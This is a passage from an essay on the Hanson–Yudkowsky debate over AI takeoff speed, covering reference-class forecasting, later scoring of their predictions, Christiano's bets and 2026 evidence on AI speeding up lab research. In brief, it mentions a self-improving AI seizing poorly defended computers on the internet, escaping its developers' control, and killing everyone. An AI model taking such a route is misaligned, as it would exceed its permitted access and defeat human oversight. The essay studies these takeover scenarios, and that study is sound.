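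Hanson replied that hundreds of researchers had at least tested their abstractions against data and each other, while Yudkowsky was asking people to trust his own. Yudkowsky then asked what would have happened to Moore's Law if computers had been able to do the work of human researchers from 1970. Hanson pointed him to Hanson's 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Yudkowsky objected that in the paper, workers became cheaper and more numerous but never thought faster. He asked how many new assumptions someone can add to a standard model before it no longer counts as tested.

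Hanson said that economists normally begin with a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers and their hours, training and speed. He allowed that a model could treat researchers' speed separately, but he gave no general answer to Yudkowsky's question. Without one, the demand for tested abstractions is hard to apply fairly. Hanson's paper also used old tools on a case that nobody had observed.

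### From faster progress to one machine in a week

Hanson's strongest objection applies regardless of whose abstractions are better. The essay's example of engineers working a million times faster supports the conclusion that progress should speed up. Hanson already believed that, since his growth modes implied an economy doubling every week to a month. But he disputed that a single system would get far ahead of everyone else, and that it would do so within weeks.

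In *What Core Argument?* Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to ruling the world. He called this sixty doublings, though it is closer to 66. To do this in a week, the AI would have to double its capability every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky answered that programmers might need years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular-scale machines. The remaining growth would come after that.

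Yudkowsky supplied several further premises. The most important was a feedback loop, which he explained with a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, but one who reinvests it gains in proportion to what he already has:

y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt)

Human brains have stayed much the same while people have improved technology. If an AI redesigned itself, each improvement would also change the designer of the next one. Yudkowsky thought this process would either stall or explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

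The self-improving programs Yudkowsky described had all stalled. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up only once. EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements and then stopped making progress. His evidence that a better AI would keep improving came largely from evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet far more capable, so he inferred that returns had not diminished up to the human level. He expected an AI to go further by correcting obvious flaws in human thinking. Hanson replied that he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

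In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson imagined a company whose demand models nearly all predict either very slow or enormous growth. The company asks for money because the enormous growth would pay so well. He argued that investors should be sceptical, since very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. He added that feedback loops are common in ordinary economies and usually add up to steady exponential growth. For example, cheaper transport allows more specialisation, which improves transport. Yudkowsky pointed out that Microsoft and Google had taken off, and that economies suffer from bad incentives and regulation that need not hold back a single mind.

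The feedback loop is a good reason to expect a different growth curve, but it does not strongly favor an explosion over other outcomes. Yudkowsky gave reasons why an AI might stall. He also wrote that a slowly improving AI might suddenly get much more hardware by renting it or taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. A takeoff could therefore begin abruptly, but this possibility does not show that it probably would.

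Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that one system would keep its lead because AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned. In 2008, AI programs with different designs represented knowledge differently, and programmers found it easier to let each one learn from raw data. An AI's improvements would then mostly stay with that AI. But Yudkowsky was assuming that a feature of existing AI research would still hold after far more capable AIs arrived, which is close to what he warned against in his own rule about levels. He admitted that this might change, and said it was up to others to show that it would.

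Hanson expected developers to adopt common standards and AIs to improve mainly by accumulating knowledge. If so, one project could get far ahead only by finding many powerful new designs in quick succession. Even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. Farming and industry had spread widely, but humans never shared their abilities with chimpanzees. Hanson said he would expect a worldwide speed-up unless the barriers to sharing were more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees.

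Yudkowsky defended the short timescale as an antiprediction in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* An antiprediction is a forecast that sounds startling only because people focus too much on a small range of outcomes, such as telling a hopeful gambler that he won't win the lottery. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 operations in a week and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky considered this a narrow range, so he expected any AI that took off to do so in less than a week or more than a century.

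He called this a naive version of the argument. It depends on counting time in powers of ten, so that the step from one second to ten is as large as the step from ten years to a hundred. That scale is a choice of abstraction, and he gave little reason to think that AI projects follow it. Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how big the universe is.

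Two days later, Yudkowsky said that his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. Two years is about 10^17 operations, in the middle of the range he had just called unlikely. Hanson noted that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. His argument therefore needs secrecy as an extra premise if takeoff is that slow.

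Yudkowsky stressed that his reasons for a fast takeoff were alternatives, any one of which could be enough. That helps his case for speed, but a local takeoff also requires the leading system to keep its gains from spreading to other systems, whichever route it takes. By the essay's own standard, he had lopsided support for faster progress, but not for one system taking over within weeks.

### Reference class tennis

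The argument resumed in 2010 on Less Wrong, a discussion site about rationality. A user called taw had dismissed the intelligence explosion by grouping it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky compared this reference class with Hanson's growth modes and offered one of his own. He called trading reference classes like this "reference class tennis".

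| Proposer | Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil | Nothing much happens |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The whole economy speeds up |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the arrival of human design | One system improves itself and leaves the rest behind |

Yudkowsky did not want anyone to rely on his reference class. He argued that, whatever happened, people could say afterwards that it had resembled the right cases and differed from the others. He preferred to reason about causes and make "weak, vague predictions", such as that some AI would eventually take off locally and not through the global economy. He gave no date or number, but this forecast is not very vague, because he took a side on the point that Hanson had asked him to prove.

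His argument was stronger when he asked why forecasters should stop after finding a reference class. The planning studies do not show that a forecast based on farming and industry will get worse if the forecaster also considers how an AI works internally.

Hanson objected that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had never claimed that one projection settled the matter. He agreed that the inside and outside views form a continuum. Towards the outside end, people use abstractions based on features whose value is widely known. Towards the inside end, they use more internal features and longer chains of inference. He was continuing the argument by questioning whether Yudkowsky's abstractions were well grounded.

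Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to end discussions, but maintained that Hanson's June 2008 post had done so. He suggested listing the past events without labels such as "singularity" and asking how much we can learn from them about AI. Hanson suggested comparing the reliability and track record of each abstraction, including "intelligence" and "self-improving".

Hanson and Yudkowsky soon disagreed about aliens in the same way. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to predict contact with aliens from earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate from the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and expect very peaceful aliens. With Hanson's continuum, people don't have to choose between the inside and outside views, but they still need a way to decide which past cases to use.

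### A rule for analogies and a proposal to drop the term

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* gives "reference class forecasting" as another name for the outside view. It also cites a post of 17 June 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier reviewed research on forecasting. He thought "outside view" had lost that meaning and proposed that people stop using the term.

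Kokotajlo had heard people use "outside view" for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. One model of when advanced AI would arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. He thought people were giving other methods undeserved credit because reference class forecasting had a good record, so he wanted them to name the method they were using.

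Yudkowsky feared that people would start calling all these methods "reference class forecasting". He proposed that a forecaster is making an analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than they differ from one another. He was now using his earlier test for novelty to decide what to call a method. He accepted extending a steady twenty-year trend for another five years, but not picking five historical events with the same outcome and declaring that a sixth belonged with them.

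A commenter doubted that the rule marked a difference in kind. Even a forecast for 2021 based on the previous ten years assumes that 2021 is similar to those years, and someone has to justify choosing ten. The rule also has the same problem as the earlier test with classes as varied as Hanson's growth modes. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction and added "analogy" to his list of replacement terms.

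Another commenter opposed dropping the term "outside view". In his experience, people usually made clear what they meant, and saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would remind them that there were others. He thought that people who trusted outside views too much needed better arguments, and that banning the term might push them towards worse inside-view reasoning. As an example, he gave recent claims that AI had reached insect-level intelligence, which people used to argue that human-level AI was near. Researchers had made similar claims decades earlier, and he thought that record deserved more weight. Someone else replied that at least one of the old claims looked like a throwaway remark.

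He also answered the complaint about reference class tennis. He said that participants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments could choose among many reference classes for every question, and that this did not seem to have caused them great trouble. He allowed that the problem might be far larger in other subjects.

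## What later predictions and takeoff forecasts show

Yudkowsky wanted a record of past clashes between surface extrapolation and lopsided causal reasoning, but he could not name one. The question came up again a year later on Less Wrong, in the comments on taw's (2009) *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. taw thought even a fairly bad reference class was more reliable than the best inside view people could realistically manage. Yudkowsky replied with a link to *The Weak Inside View*, and taw asked whether there was any evidence that the method did much better than chance.

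Hanson said he was sceptical too, but would defer to systematic data. He wanted a list of past topics with dates, what each style of analysis had suggested, and who turned out to be right. He noted that this would mean using an outside view to decide which view was more reliable.

Yudkowsky's objection from 2005 applies to this list too, because whoever compiles it would have to choose a reference class for each topic. Another commenter in the thread asked about meeting a bear, given that most land mammals are harmless but most carnivorous predators are dangerous. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are probably tiny insects.

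### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a Less Wrong user scored only the predictions in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book. Using a single document of about 700 pages made it harder to select only the best or worst forecasts of either man. The user looked for claims on which strong evidence had since arrived, and asked whether someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by events.

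Yudkowsky won on Cyc, a database of facts that programmers write by hand as logical statements. Hanson had thought Cyc was promising and had expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky had thought it contained almost no real knowledge of the world and had suggested replacing its English names with random symbols to see what it could still do. Modern language models do far more than Cyc without using it. The scorer also gave Yudkowsky a little credit for expecting AI to arrive before whole brain emulation. Hanson had thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first, but both men had been very unsure about dates.

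Hanson made the better prediction about whether AI systems could share what they learn. Yudkowsky had argued that if two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Hanson had concluded from older technologies, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, that inventions start out in many styles and then converge. By 2023 most leading systems used the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement made for text could also help with images or speech.

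The scorer also sided with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson thought AI succeeded when cheaper hardware let people "implement old methods more vigorously". This describes AlexNet well, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Its makers took neural networks, an old idea, and used graphics chips to train a much larger one in a week. For the rest of the decade, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months.

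Two other disputes were too vague to settle. Yudkowsky had said that perhaps ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, but neither man had made clear what counted as an insight. Yudkowsky also thought that a well-designed AI could do without most of the knowledge people have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero is evidence for his view, since in 2017 it learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, but language models favor Hanson's because they learn from a large share of everything people have written.

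Overall, the scorer thought Hanson had done a little better, though the result could range from a tie to a clear win for him depending on how the topics were weighted. Commenters disagreed with some of the calls. Two would have given Yudkowsky the point on sharing, because developers usually train each new model from scratch and have no easy way to transfer what one language model knows into another. On computing power, one commenter imagined a time traveller taking either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and thought researchers with the papers would get a long way on the hardware they had.

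It helps to separate the claims that gave only a direction from the bolder ones.

| Claim | Type | Call in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc will not lead to capable AI (Yudkowsky) | Direction | Yudkowsky | Unchanged |
| AI will come before brain emulation (Yudkowsky) | Direction | Yudkowsky, narrowly | Firmer, because AI is much further ahead |
| AI designs will converge and improvements will spread (Hanson) | Direction | Hanson | True of basic designs, but companies keep some methods secret |
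| A human-level mind could run on a 1996 desktop (Yudkowsky) | Bold | Hanson | Unchanged |
| About ten insights are missing (Yudkowsky) | Bold | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI can do without most human knowledge (Yudkowsky) | Bold | Unclear | Unclear, because models now also learn by trial and error but still start from human text |

Yudkowsky's modest claims did better than his bold ones, as one would expect from the 2008 essay. But Hanson's prediction about sharing was equally modest, and he got it from a reference class. With so few claims, the scores are better evidence for keeping forecasts modest than for preferring either method. Causal arguments can also be hard to refute. Nobody has built the kind of mind described in the desktop claim, but a program for one could still exist.

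### A causal story against smooth trends

Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in September 2021 that AI had moved further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had predicted, with systems such as the language model GPT-3 generalising more widely and from simpler designs. He was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to transform the world, but along fairly smooth trends.

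In a 2018 essay, Christiano had made a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% that was usual at the time. He reasoned that people would build a slightly worse AI before they built an extremely powerful one, and that the slightly worse one would already be changing the economy. If an AI could take off in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have taken off first.

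Yudkowsky thought growth would stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that every breakthrough has precursors, but said they often have little effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our impact. He also returned to the example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average and grows if it leads to 1.001.

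Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default and explaining away each exception. The complaint has some merit, but Yudkowsky had chosen his own examples too, and the argument was turning into another game of reference class tennis.

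Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement by betting on almost anything to do with AI, science or technology, but he and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a suitable bet. Yudkowsky expected "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", so for the next few years he would extrapolate the same trends as Christiano. He also cared little about revenue or benchmark scores, which were the easiest things to bet on.

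When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, Christiano suggested that its value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most $320 million after five years. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. AI coding tools were earning billions of dollars a year by the end of 2025, so Christiano's guess was much too low. Yudkowsky's statement wasn't a successful prediction either, because it ruled out almost nothing.

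Even good bets would have taken a long time to settle the argument. Christiano considered eight surprising events, to each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky a 12% chance. If none of them happened, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a factor of only

(0.96 / 0.88)^8 ≈ 2.0

If exactly one happened, they would shift towards Yudkowsky by

(0.12 / 0.04) × (0.88 / 0.96)^7 ≈ 1.6

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. He suspected that theorem-proving programs lacked one technique and would improve quickly once they had it. Christiano, who planned to extend the trends in existing benchmarks, gave it less than 4%, though he became less confident after looking at some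 recent contests.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. On the original figures, that shifts the odds towards Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least four. This is probably the closest thing to the clash he had looked for in 2008, and the result favored the causal story. But it was a single event, and Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely.

Christiano expected enormous investment in AI before any takeoff, eventually in the trillions, along with much higher company valuations and a rush to make more chips. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on AI data centres, which is closer to Christiano's forecast. But Christiano also expected the chipmaker Nvidia to lose its high profit margins and fall behind other companies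 exposed to AI, and it instead became the most valuable company in the world.

One commenter on the exchange noted that GPT-3 predicted text about as well as earlier progress suggested it would, but doubted that anyone in 2018 had said which new abilities would appear at that level. A forecaster can extend the right trend correctly and still not know when a model will be able to write useful software or escape its developers' control.

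### Putting numbers on the feedback loop

In 2008 Yudkowsky declined to say how much faster progress would become. Later forecasters, including some at the research group Forethought in 2025, turned the feedback loop into a model that depends largely on one number. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a fixed amount of computing power can achieve with it, and let R be all the research done so far. Leaving out constants,

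A = R^r

The number r measures how well research pays off. When cumulative research doubles, software improves by a factor of 2^r. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to A:

dR/dt = A

Combining the two equations gives the growth rate of A:

(dA/dt) / A = r × A^(1 − 1/r)

Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/r). If r is 1.2, that factor is about 1.12, so growth gets 12% faster with every doubling. If r is 0.8, the factor is about 0.84, so growth gets 16% slower. If r is exactly 1, growth is a steady exponential. The following figures show how these changes compound when the first doubling takes six months.

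| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% slower | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12% faster | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r = 1.2, the doublings keep getting shorter and the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years, though real software would run into limits first. In Yudkowsky's old calculation about chip designers running on their own chips, each doubling took half as long as the one before. No finite value of r gives that much acceleration, because each doubling is faster than the last by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r), which is always less than 2.

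Yudkowsky claimed that self-improvement would either stall or explode. In this model, it stalls if r is below 1 and explodes if r is above 1. He was right that steady growth requires r to be exactly 1. But in the model, growth can look steady for years when r is close to 1, and an explosion can begin slowly.

A bottleneck can make growth slow down instead of speeding up. AI researchers need computers for their experiments, so making the software twice as good may not double the useful research. Suppose research effort grows only as A^0.8. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.8 − 1/r). With r = 1.2, the growth rate falls by about 2% per doubling instead of rising by 12%.

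The model is more exact than the weak inside view, but forecasters still have to estimate r. They can do this from the history of human research, which means assuming that a past pattern will hold for a new kind of researcher. By Lucas's reasoning, this is safer than extending the growth rate itself. But the estimate has to be quite accurate, because values slightly below and slightly above 1 lead to opposite conclusions.

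### Has AI research sped up?

By 2026 forecasters could look for the speed-up directly, because AI was doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied one of those companies, Anthropic, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

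METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models' scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The acceleration is fairly clear, but its size depends a good deal on how one measures it.

Outsiders can't check much of the remaining evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. In the old argument about sharing, Hanson was right that AI systems would become similar enough for improvements to carry over from one to another, but a company can still keep its lead by keeping its findings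 secret.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document stated this with less certainty. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

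Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited AI with some of his lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

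Help from AI does not always speed up progress. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab could need more and more of that help just to keep its old pace, much as chip designers came to need computers to keep up with Moore's Law.

The evidence from Anthropic supports Yudkowsky's prediction that better and faster researchers would speed up progress, although people were still doing part of the work. It provides little evidence about whether r is above 1, because AI could double the pace of research once, by taking over routine work, without making each later improvement arrive sooner than the last. Testing this would require tracking the pace over several more generations of models and separating the effect of AI from that of extra computing power and staff. The evidence also doesn't settle whether a takeoff would be local, since that would require one system to outpace the rest of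 the world, which is far more than one company working twice as fast.

Faster research may also take a long time to change anything outside the laboratory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will be transformative, but the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only what the models can do on well-specified tasks, so it isn't evidence about how quickly people and organisations will change.

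Yudkowsky had also told Christiano that regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI from raising world output much, although he expected an AI to get around them eventually. So slow economic growth would fit his forecast as well as theirs, at least until a takeoff began. If output doubled over four years, Christiano's test would count against Yudkowsky, but years of ordinary growth would not show which of the others was right.
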